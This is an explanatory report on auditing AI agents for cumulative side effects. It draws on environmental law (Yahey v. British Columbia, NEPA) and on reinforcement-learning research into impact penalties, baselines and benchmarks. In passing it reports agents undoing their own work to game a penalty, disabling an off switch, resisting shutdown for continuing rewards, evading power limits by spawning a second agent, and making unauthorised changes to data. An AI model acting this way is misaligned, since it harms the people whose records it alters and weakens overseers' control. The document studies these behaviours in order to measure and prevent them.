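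In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, decided on 29 June 2021, Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for Blueberry. She found that 73 to 85 per cent of the area it claimed lay within 250 metres of a disturbance, and 84 to 91 per cent within 500 metres. *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, traces these ranges to studies from 2016 and 2018. Canada's disturbance limit for caribou, which also uses a 500-metre margin around human disturbance, is 35 per cent of a herd's range. The court's 500-metre figures are far above that limit, though the two measures may not count exactly the same disturbances. Burke also found that caribou in the area were in serious decline and that moose had declined overall.

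The court did not base its ruling on any single bad permit. As Smith and Jones set out, it found that the province had broken the treaty by allowing development on this scale without assessing the total or making sure that Blueberry could still use its rights. Much of the judgment concerns how officials made their decisions:

- Officials who wanted to address cumulative effects had no power to refuse a permit because of them. They could only ask for measures to reduce the harm.
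- When Blueberry complained, officials persistently replied that someone would deal with the problem "elsewhere, at other tables, through other policies or frameworks".
- Every type of protected wildlife area had exceptions that let development continue, and no rule stated what should happen if disturbance reached a threshold.
- The province's Cumulative Effects Framework, which sets no limits, suffered long delays and left the existing laws unchanged. The judge called the result "largely business as usual".
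- The province promoted rapid oil and gas development while it claimed to be managing the effects.

The court barred the province from authorising further activities that breach the treaty, but delayed the ban for six months. It also ordered the two sides to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. According to *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021), no court had previously held that the cumulative effects of many projects could breach a treaty.

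The province did not appeal the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* reports that the province and Blueberry later resolved the dispute, although it was too early to tell how well the arrangement would work. Indigenous groups elsewhere in Canada have since brought almost identical claims.

Blueberry could bring this case because it held a treaty right that the combined effects had damaged. People without such a right might have had to challenge permits one at a time, and no single permit would have looked like the cause of the damage.

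### Regional assessment as a remedy

Many critics propose assessing whole regions instead of individual projects. Duinker and Greig want governments to compare several plans for the future of an ecologically meaningful area, such as a watershed. Most small projects could then skip their own cumulative assessment, while large ones would show how they fit the regional results and pay part of the cost. Duinker and Greig would prefer to abolish project-level cumulative assessment altogether, but they think this impractical because the law requires such assessments and too few regional plans exist to replace them.

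The audit of the Bureau of Land Management gives the idea some support, because the agency's broader plans stated methods, scope and sources more often than its site-specific documents did. But better documents don't guarantee better decisions. Duinker and Greig mention a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in southern Ontario, that planners developed but nobody put into practice. British Columbia had a province-wide framework and still lost in court. Duinker and Greig also don't compare regions with such assessments to similar regions without them, so the case for the remedy is mostly expert opinion. The remedy probably works only if somebody sets a limit in advance and has the power to refuse anything that would exceed it.

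### When cumulative analysis changed the outcome

*Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* (2026) offers the best defence of the practice. It examines six US infrastructure and resource projects from 1962 to 2025 and considers whether officials would have approved them on their direct effects alone. In all six, the direct effects resembled those of projects the government had authorised. In five, the cumulative analysis gave officials or courts grounds to deny, cancel or substantially restrict the project, for example because it would pollute a whole watershed or attract further development. Nobody did such an analysis for the sixth, and the damage spread across an entire river basin and required very expensive restoration.

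These cases show that cumulative analysis can stop a harmful project that would otherwise look acceptable, but not how often it does, because the study deliberately covers large, contested projects whose cumulative effects far exceed their direct ones. The analysis has the best chance of mattering in such projects. Opponents with lawyers probably also helped, and the study describes the analysis as necessary but not sufficient. In some cases, the link between analysis and outcome is inferred because officials didn't record it. A large sample of routine permits would be a harder test, and the Yukon record suggests that cumulative analysis would do much worse on it.

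US agencies now have more freedom to leave out cumulative effects analysis. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. For decades, one set of White House regulations set out how more than 80 agencies should do this and defined cumulative impact. The White House withdrew the regulations in early 2025, and on 3 July several agencies announced their own procedures. The environmental law organisation Earthjustice and other groups called the result a patchwork in their comments on the new procedures. In a letter, a group of states called the agriculture department's version unlawful and asked it to withdraw the rule entirely (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

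The Supreme Court had already narrowed the law on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the court ruled 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference. It also held that an agency need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that agencies used to ask which effects they could foresee and may now ask only which ones they regulate. His example is the Keystone XL oil pipeline, where the most disputed parts of the reviews concerned extracting the oil at one end and refining and burning it at the other. The ruling would have let the agency leave those parts out.

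The ruling still allows agencies to study cumulative effects, but as of 2026 no government-wide regulation specifies how. Opponents will also find it harder to persuade a court that an agency should have included a separate project. Agencies may now omit some of the kinds of effects that mattered in the six-project study, such as further development and emissions elsewhere in the supply chain.

### Signs for an auditor of an agent programme

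None of this evidence concerns AI agents, but an auditor can look for the same failures in a company that runs them. The signs below are analogies that use the office agent as the example.

| Failure in environmental practice | Sign in an agent programme |
|---|---|
| Each developer assesses only its own project | Every team counts its own agent's errors, but nobody can give the total number of strays in the contact list |
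| The developer wants approval | The team that wants to release the agent writes the assessment, and no assessment has ever delayed or changed a release |
| No limit, or a limit with no consequences | No document states a limit, or a document states one but not who must act when the total reaches it |
| Assessors drop effects that look insignificant alone | The report leaves out effects because they are "minor", without adding them up |
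| Assessors mention cumulative effects but don't analyse them | The report has a paragraph on long-term effects but gives no period, method or data |
| Assessors take a short view of the future | The forecast assumes 500 tasks a day, although the company plans to buy a second agent |
| Companies split projects or enlarge them by amendment | The agent has gained access through many small requests, and nobody has reviewed all its permissions together |
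| Maps leave out neighbouring projects | The report gives the agent's errors as a share of all records and ignores other programs that change the same records |
| Nobody checks whether remedies work | The company relies on a clean-up script but has never counted the strays that it misses |
| Officials can't refuse permits and pass complaints on | Reviewers can request changes but can't stop the agent, and staff complaints go from team to team |

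Reports that compare each release only with the last one are a particularly useful warning sign, because they can hide steady growth. Suppose the company updates the office agent every month and accepts any update that creates at most 5 per cent more strays than the previous version. If every update uses the full allowance, the agent goes from 5 strays a day to about 9 after a year. With the 6 a day from the sales staff and the import program, and the same 1 per cent daily clean-up, strays would eventually settle at about 27 per cent of the list instead of 21.6 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.) All twelve reports would correctly describe the change as within tolerance. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would reveal the growth, although choosing the right starting point is difficult.

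Permissions are easier to check, because an auditor can compare the access the company first approved with the access the agent has today. If the agent started with the contact list and can now edit the ledger, share folders and email suppliers, the original approval is as poor a guide to its present risks as the first 11 square kilometres were to the Keg property.

A sign is a reason to look further, and some signs will have innocent explanations. For example, a new programme may never have delayed a release because it has had only two releases. Tidy paperwork can also mislead. Hague and colleagues' scores measured what assessors wrote, not what happened to the porpoises, and longer documents tended to score higher. An auditor should therefore also choose one component, such as the contact list, and count the stray entries independently.

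## Choosing the baseline: side-effect measures and their benchmarks

To decide what an agent has changed, an auditor has to compare the present state with a baseline state. The previous release is a poor baseline, since every monthly update can look harmless while errors grow. If the baseline is instead the state on a fixed past date, the agent won't have caused every difference, because staff and other programs also change data such as a contact list.

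Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this choice closely between 2017 and 2020. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns which actions earn more. The reward usually covers only the task. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may not think of the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Early AI researchers met a similar difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to specify everything that an action does not change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for changing things:

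total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the agent's action, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* is from *b*, and *β* is the weight on the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour reduces the reward only slightly, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

### Three baselines and their errors

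The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent arrived. An auditor who uses it blames the agent for everything that anyone has changed since. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show what an agent learns when it is penalized for differences from the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it, although this has nothing to do with its task. Using the starting state can also hide harm. Suppose a contact list starts with 100 stray entries, and the staff remove 50 while the agent adds 50. The list still has 100 stray entries, so a comparison with the starting state shows no change.

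The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. A penalty for deviating from this baseline ignores changes that would have happened anyway, such as the eaten sushi, but counts the agent's intended results. In another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would be in pieces, so the unbroken vase adds to the penalty at every later step. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

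"Never acted" can also mean either that nobody switched the agent on or that it was on and did nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Office staff, for example, may stop checking a list because they believe the agent looks after it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but skipped the latest one. Each change counts only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. But harm already under way becomes part of the baseline. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does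 next, so the measure does not count the breakage.

A partial remedy is to compare forecasts of what would happen after each of the two states if the agent did nothing more. The vase breaks in only one forecast, so the agent is penalized for dropping it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this isn't enough. An agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because the broken vase is by then the default outcome.

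For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends running the inaction baseline from the beginning. To discourage the bad kind of offsetting, it suggests rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that the agent would lose its reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that continuing rewards give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

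Most of this dispute concerns training. The main argument for the stepwise baseline is much weaker when an auditor measures an agent's effects afterwards, because the audit does not teach the agent to put vases back on belts. The problem returns if managers use the score to train or instruct the agent, because the agent may then reverse work that colleagues rely on. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests comparing over a window of medium length, because undoing a recent change is often desirable, as with the door, but undoing an old one can do severe harm, since people may have made decisions based on it.

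Doing nothing can be dangerous too. If a program driving a car on a winding road stops acting, the car crashes, so a measure that uses inaction as its baseline would not penalize the program for spilling coffee in the car. An office agent that stops halfway through moving the ledger to new software would leave the company with two incomplete ledgers. In such cases, a sensible baseline is a safe default, such as finishing the move, and someone who knows the work has to specify it.

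### Two measures of distance

The auditor also needs a way to measure how far the present state is from the baseline. One option is to measure how hard it would be to return. But if the agent has done anything irreversible, returning is impossible, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead asks how many possible states have become harder to reach:

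*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*b*; *x*) is how easily the agent could reach *x* from the baseline, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is the same measure from the present state. Formally, *R* is the expected value of *γⁿ*, where *n* is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route and *γ* is a number above 0 and at most 1. When *γ* is 1, *R* is the chance of ever reaching *x*. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents states that have become easier to reach from cancelling out those that have become harder.

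For example, suppose an agent manages a list of two records, A and B, which it can delete but not restore. The list has four possible states: both records, only A, only B, and neither. With both records present, the agent can reach all four. After it deletes B, it can reach only two, so with *γ* equal to 1 the relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with the task, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

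Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

total reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

In these formulas, *s* is the present state, *a* is the action being considered and ∅ is doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent would expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Each sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of reward, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, like *β* above.

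The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. Getting better at useful things is not a problem in itself, but a measure that counted only losses would not penalize an agent for disabling its off switch, which greatly increases what the agent can achieve compared with being off.

Both methods assume that an action which closes off many options probably closes off some that people care about. The measures therefore need no list of valued components, but they can't distinguish valuable options from worthless ones.

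### Results in small test worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a test suite of small grid worlds. Each world gives the agent a reward and keeps a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer really wanted. In one world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable.

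Krakovna and colleagues used this box world together with the sushi and vase worlds. They trained a simple learning program for 10,000 attempts in each world and averaged the results of 20 runs. The measure based on returning to the baseline failed in the box world with every baseline, because both paths are irreversible and so receive the same penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility performed nearly perfectly there. With the starting state as the baseline, these two measures made the agent take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions of them made the agent put the vase back on the belt. Both measures avoided all three faults when combined with the stepwise baseline.

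These are best-case results. For each penalty, the researchers chose the *β* that gave the highest hidden performance score. A real-world designer wouldn't have that score. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase only to put it back, and stopping a moving pallet that was none of its business:

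| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

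The agent in the top row had a perfect model of its world, but a version that had to learn without one failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that the same few kinds of damage interfere with most goals in these worlds.

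The exact form of relative reachability does not scale easily. Neither does the 2020 method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the largest world Krakovna and colleagues tried in 2020, with three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

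### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test in which the surroundings change even if the agent does nothing. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. The agent moves around, adding or removing cells to build patterns in marked places or clear away red ones, and then leaves through an exit. Nearby green patterns are fragile but have no effect on its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

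With random growth, no single state shows what the grid would have looked like without the agent. SafeLife therefore compares two sets of states:

1. The program runs a copy of the level without the agent for as many steps as the agent took.
2. It runs this copy for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds each type of cell.
3. It does the same from the point where the agent stopped, with the agent taking no further part.
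4. It calculates the earth-mover distance between the two results, which is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of cells into the other, as if moving heaps of earth.

Moving a cell adds to the score in proportion to how far it moves, up to a maximum of 1, which is also what creating or destroying a cell adds. Both copies keep running after the agent has finished, so damage that appears only later still counts. In levels with random growth, even two runs without an agent produce a score above zero. With 1,000 states, that score is roughly 10 per cent of the average number of randomly growing cells, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states. An auditor in an office needs a similar figure for ordinary variation before blaming an agent for a small difference.

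In static levels, agents with no side-effect penalty completed 76 per cent of the removal task and caused 27 per cent of the possible damage to green patterns. For the creation task, the figures were 48 and 35 per cent. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals, but further gains in skill did not reduce them.

Wainwright and Eckersley then penalised agents for every cell that differed from the starting state. In static levels, a strong penalty cut damage in the removal task from 27 to 10 per cent, but it also cut task completion from 76 to 53 per cent. In levels with spawners, even a mild penalty raised disturbance of the yellow patterns in the removal task from 9 to 91 per cent, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the grid as it had been. This is the same as the sushi problem, except that here the agent could do much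 more to prevent change.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. On four tasks, the agent caused between 28 and about 75 per cent of the side effects of an agent trained the same way without the penalty. In the task with spawners, it caused 39 per cent of the side effects and earned 111 per cent of the reward, but it earned less reward on one of the other tasks. An agent penalised for differing from the starting state caused fewer side effects than this one in two static tasks but usually earned no reward in the task with spawners. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) trained a second agent only to avoid side effects and used it to restrain the first. The second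 agent could be reused on new tasks without retraining, but settings that reduced side effects often reduced performance as well.

### What researchers have done since

The agents in these older experiments were small programs that didn't use language and were trained for one kind of puzzle. Each level started afresh, so no damage carried over from one to the next. The longest benchmark runs lasted about 1,000 steps, equivalent to two days of tasks for the office agent. The results show which errors a bad baseline causes, and these errors would occur with any agent, but the results don't predict how much harm a current language-model agent does.

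Later work applies the same ideas in new settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by letting the designer replace the *Q* values with any scoring function. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with a mathematical guarantee on the rate of violations but not on their total.

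Work on language-model agents often addresses the problem with training examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small models on actions they must not produce. None of the variants learned to ask for clarification when a request could refer to more than one contact, a situation where an office agent might edit the wrong entry.

Others have tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) predicts how the performance indicators of a system run by a language model would have changed if the user had given a different instruction. In 100 test cases, its predictions were closer to the true alternative than those of two simpler methods. An auditor needs the same kind of estimate, but predicting months without any agent is harder than predicting the result of a different instruction.

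### One deleted record a day

None of these experiments tested harm that builds up slowly over hundreds of days. A simple example shows how the measures would cope. An agent deletes one of a company's 1,000 customer records every day, and nobody can restore them. A daily check allows the loss of 0.5 per cent of the original list, or 5 records. The agent loses 0.1 per cent a day, so every day passes, yet after 200 days a fifth of the records are gone. An agent that used the full allowance would empty the list in the same time without failing once. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

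The three baselines give different answers on day 200, especially if staff also add a new customer every day:

| Baseline | Nobody else changes the list | Staff add one record a day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 200 of 1,000 records missing (20%) | No change in the number of records; record by record, 200 missing and 200 new |
| Agent never acted | 200 of 1,000 missing (20%) | 200 of 1,200 missing (16.7%) |
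| Agent skipped its latest step | 1 missing | 1 missing |

If nobody else changes the list, the starting state and the inaction baseline agree, and both reveal the lost records. Once staff add records, an auditor who compares only the current record count with the starting count finds nothing wrong. Comparing record by record reveals the missing ones but also picks up 200 changes that staff made. Only the inaction baseline isolates the agent's own contribution. The stepwise baseline shows the same small loss on day 200 as on day 1.

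The choice of distance measure also matters. If every combination of present and missing records counts as a possible state, each deletion halves the number of states the agent can still reach. When the baseline is a world without the agent, relative reachability (with *γ* equal to 1) gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ after *k* deletions, which is 0.5 after one deletion, 0.999 after ten and almost exactly 1 after 200. Losing ten records therefore gets almost the same penalty as losing 200. With the stepwise baseline and one deletion a day, the penalty is 0.5 on the first day, 0.25 on the second and about one in a million on the twentieth. If the daily limit were 0.5 per cent of the maximum penalty, the agent would fail the check for the first seven days and pass it every day after that.

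Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest giving some states more weight or using a representative selection of them, which could fix this. Attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per record, "keep this record", gives more sensible results. Each deletion removes one of the remaining goals, so the scaled penalty is 0.1 per cent on day 1 and about 0.125 per cent on day 200. But because the scale shrinks with the list, a limit of 0.5 per cent would not stop the agent until day 802, when 801 records are gone.

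### Does adding up the steps help?

One fix is to keep a running total of the daily losses. This works here because 200 losses of 0.1 per cent add up to 20 per cent.

The sum of the daily entries is reliable when each entry is the change in distance from one continuing baseline. If *d*₁ is the distance from the no-agent state on day 1, *d*₂ the distance on day 2 and so on, the entries are *d*₁ − 0, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₃ − *d*₂ and so on. When they are added, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the distance on the last day. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) built a penalty of this kind in *All’s Well That Ends Well* and proved that its total depends only on the agent's final impact. In their grid-world tests, the penalty prevented side effects while letting agents finish their tasks.

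Naiff and Goel's penalty comes from reinforcement learning, where later rewards usually count for less. They give the total as *γ*ᵀ × *d*, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* is the final distance. If *γ* is 0.99 and each day is one step, the 200 missing records count as about 27 after 200 days. This discounting makes slow harm look small, so an auditor who adds up losses should leave it out.

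Adding up stepwise comparisons is less reliable because the sum can overcount or undercount losses. If the agent deletes a record and restores it from a backup the next day, a sum that counts only losses shows one record missing when none is. Undercounting is more serious. Suppose that on day 1 the agent changes a setting so that the database itself deletes a record every night. From then on, the deletion would happen whether or not the agent acted, so the stepwise comparison shows no missing records on any day, and the total after 200 days is zero. A nine-day forecast would reveal nine of the losses. A 200-day forecast would reveal them all, but few people can predict a company's database that far ahead.

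The same gap appears when an agent starts another program. Naiff and Goel recount an argument that an agent can get around limits on its own power by creating a second agent, because the measure covers only what the first one can do. A measure based on the state of the world doesn't have this gap, so the auditor should count the actual records and not rely only on a log of the agent's actions.

Harm that starts only past a threshold is hard to measure for a different reason. Suppose the company can reconstruct its yearly accounts as long as at least 850 of the original records survive. By this standard, the first 150 deletions do no harm. On day 151 the accounts become impossible to reconstruct, and a stepwise measure of harm attributes the entire loss to that day's deletion, even though it was just like the earlier ones. The sum of the daily harms is correct, but it stays at zero until the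 loss can no longer be prevented.

A better baseline doesn't solve this, because comparing with the starting state or with a world without the agent would also show zero harm until day 151. The auditor has to measure the amount of change as well as the harm. If somebody knows the limit, the auditor can give a useful warning on day 100 by reporting that 100 records are gone and that the company can lose only 50 more without harm.

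### The shifting baseline

People can lose track of a slow change even without a badly designed check. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baselines" in 1995 for lowered expectations about nature. The publisher of *Shifting baselines* (Jackson, Alexander and Sala, 2011) describes each generation as regarding a "progressively poorer natural world as normal". Each generation can describe accurately what was lost in its own time and still miss most of the decline.

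Staff turnover could have the same effect on the customer records. Suppose four managers look after the list in turn, for 50 days each, and each treats the number of records on arrival as normal. They start with 1,000, 950, 900 and 850 records, and each loses 50, which is 5.0, 5.3, 5.6 and 5.9 per cent respectively. None of them has reason to report the overall loss of 20 per cent. The stepwise baseline is the extreme case, equivalent to a new manager arriving every morning.

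An auditor chooses a stepwise baseline on purpose, whereas people adopt a shifting one without noticing. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Monbiot says that people in Britain regard hills grazed bare by sheep as natural. Pauly replies that restoring lost memory requires information about the past, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal. Similarly, a company without old backups might have only imperfect evidence of what the list used to contain, such as old invoices, emailed spreadsheets and the recollections of long-serving staff.

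An old baseline may be a poor target. A customer list from five years ago, for example, may have been full of errors, and restoring it could undo later improvements.

### Which baselines to store, and how to estimate the rest

The safest time to prepare is before deployment, because nobody can go back later to record the first day. A company should store:

- A complete, dated copy of every valued component's data, such as the ledger and the contact list, in a place where the agent can't change it.
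- Earlier copies covering at least a year, if they exist, to show how things were changing before the agent arrived.
- The first approved version of the agent, with its settings and permissions, so that reviewers can compare every later release with it.
- A log, running from the first day, of who or what made each change and what the data looked like before and after. Changes made by scripts and settings that the agent created should count as the agent's.
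- A written definition of "no agent".

The definition needs care because the work still has to be done if the agent is removed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that studies of side effects usually compare an agent with inaction, and describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. Suppose the office agent adds 5 stray contacts a day and staff doing the same tasks would add 3. The agent adds 5 more strays a day than if the work were left undone, and the company needs this figure to check the list against its limit. It adds 2 more than staff would, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the agent.

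The company should settle the definition of the baseline before anyone sees the results. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to charge for the risks of agents' actions. In its scheme, the contract specifies the default action so that the operator can't pick a more favorable one after seeing the charge. The same rule would stop the team that runs the office agent from switching between the two comparisons.

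Nobody can observe the no-agent state once the agent is running, so the auditor has to estimate it. If the log is good enough, the best method is to take the stored copy and apply every logged change except the agent's. For the customer records, the auditor would start with 1,000 and add the 200 that staff entered, for a total of 1,200. This method uses what staff actually did rather than their average behaviour, and Krakovna and colleagues explain why that is better in an appendix to the 2020 paper. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10 per cent of visits, a fair comparison depends on whether this was one of those visits. They couldn't see how to do this outside a simulation, but an office log contains much of the missing information.

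Replaying the log fails when people react to the agent. If a clerk re-enters a customer whom the agent deleted, the replayed list contains that customer twice. The auditor can look for such reactions by checking for staff changes to records that the agent had already changed, and leave those staff changes out of the replay. Work that staff stopped doing because the agent arrived does not appear in the log, so the auditor needs records from before deployment to identify it.

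Without a usable log, the auditor can extend the earlier trend. Suppose the list held 1,000 records when the agent arrived and had grown by 0.8 to 1.2 records a day over the previous year. After 200 days it should hold 1,160 to 1,240, so if it still holds 1,000, it is short by 160 to 240. The range matters more than the midpoint, and the auditor should test the method on an earlier period without the agent to see how often it raises a false alarm. The estimate becomes less reliable over time, because a new product or a bad year for sales would change the trend. Comparison with similar offices that have no agent can help separate such causes from the agent's effects.

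Switching the agent off for a week shows how the list changes from its current, damaged state, but not what the list would have been if the agent had never run. If the nightly deletions continue during the pause, however, the auditor has found the changed setting.

A regular report should show the starting state, the estimated no-agent state, and the margin left before the limit side by side. A large gap between the two baselines means something besides the agent is changing the component, and the owner may need to deal with that first. After an alarm, the stepwise comparison can help the auditor find the actions that caused the loss.

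## Counting unrequested changes in single tasks

Estimating how an agent will affect a company's records over a year starts with the number of unrequested changes it leaves per task. The company can measure this rate before deployment by giving the agent test tasks on a copy of its data. If no other person or program works in the copy, the data would have stayed in its starting state without the agent. This makes the measurement simpler than in SafeLife, where patterns grew even when the agent did nothing.

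### Comparing the data before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, test agents on 224 tasks in working replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They find unrequested changes by subtraction:

1. Copy every table in the database before the agent starts and again after it finishes.
2. List the records that are only in the second copy (added), only in the first (deleted), or in both but with different contents (modified).
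3. Ignore fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
4. Cross off the changes that the task requires. Each requirement states the table, the kind of change, the expected values and the number of records.
5. Treat whatever remains as a side effect.

In this benchmark, one leftover change reduces the task's score to zero. The pass rate therefore mixes side effects with unfinished work and doesn't reveal how often agents changed something extra. An auditor who wants a rate should keep the leftovers and classify them. Suppose somebody asks the office agent to correct the phone number of a supplier called Harding:

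| Difference between the two copies | Class |
|---|---|
| Harding has the new phone number | Requested |
| Harding's entry has a new "last updated" time | Ignored |
| A second entry for Harding exists | Unrequested: duplicate |
| Harding's delivery notes are gone | Unrequested: destruction |
| Harding's payment term is 60 days instead of 30 | Unrequested: wrong change |

The three classes of unrequested changes follow *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a study of what agents do after their own code fails.

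The number of write commands in an agent's log is a poor substitute for a count of actual changes, though it is easier to get. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that worked through a command line attempted 3.30 writes per task, compared with 1.23 for an agent that used ready-made tools, but the platform refused 31 per cent of the command-line agent's attempts, and those changed nothing. In the log of a third agent, which clicked through web pages, a click that submits a form looked the same as one that opens a menu.

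A comparison also misses changes outside the tables it covers. Trofimov and Novikov's snapshots skipped large tables, so changes to shopping carts never appeared. Empty snapshots also made it look as if agents had deleted records. They found these faults by running the comparison on cases where they knew the answer. An auditor can do the same by adding a stray contact by hand and checking that the comparison reports it.

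For the office agent, the copies should include sharing settings and scheduled jobs as well as business records, so that a changed setting like the one behind the nightly deletions would appear on the first day. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) lists permissions, credentials, open commitments and the conditions that trigger later work among the things that persist between an agent's tasks.

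### The requested change and everything else

A correct run must satisfy both a postcondition, that the requested change happened, and a frame condition, that nothing else changed. An agent that corrects Harding's phone number but erases the delivery notes satisfies the postcondition and violates the frame condition. A tester can check the postcondition by looking up a few values known in advance, but has to examine all the other data to check the frame condition.

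A tester can check both by comparing the final data with a complete expected state, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does for 507 business tasks. If several outcomes are acceptable, the tester has to allow for each.

The tester also has to decide what a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks a list of authorised changes. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2 per cent included a change not on the list. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent. A benchmark that checks only the goal would count those runs as successes. The overall rate falls to 13.3 per cent if the agent may make further changes to an item it already had permission to change, and to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible to outsiders count.

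People don't always agree on these boundaries. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes from the benchmark and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. A company should therefore write down its rule before testing, as with the baseline.

The benchmark's rates are also probably higher than an office would see, because its designers built a trap into each task. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice has sent two with that subject. In such ambiguous tasks, agents made a change without asking first in 38.8 per cent of runs, compared with an 8.4 per cent rate of unauthorised changes in the other tasks. The overall rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models. Instructing three of the models to ask before making risky changes cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but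 also lowered their success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Which actions to examine

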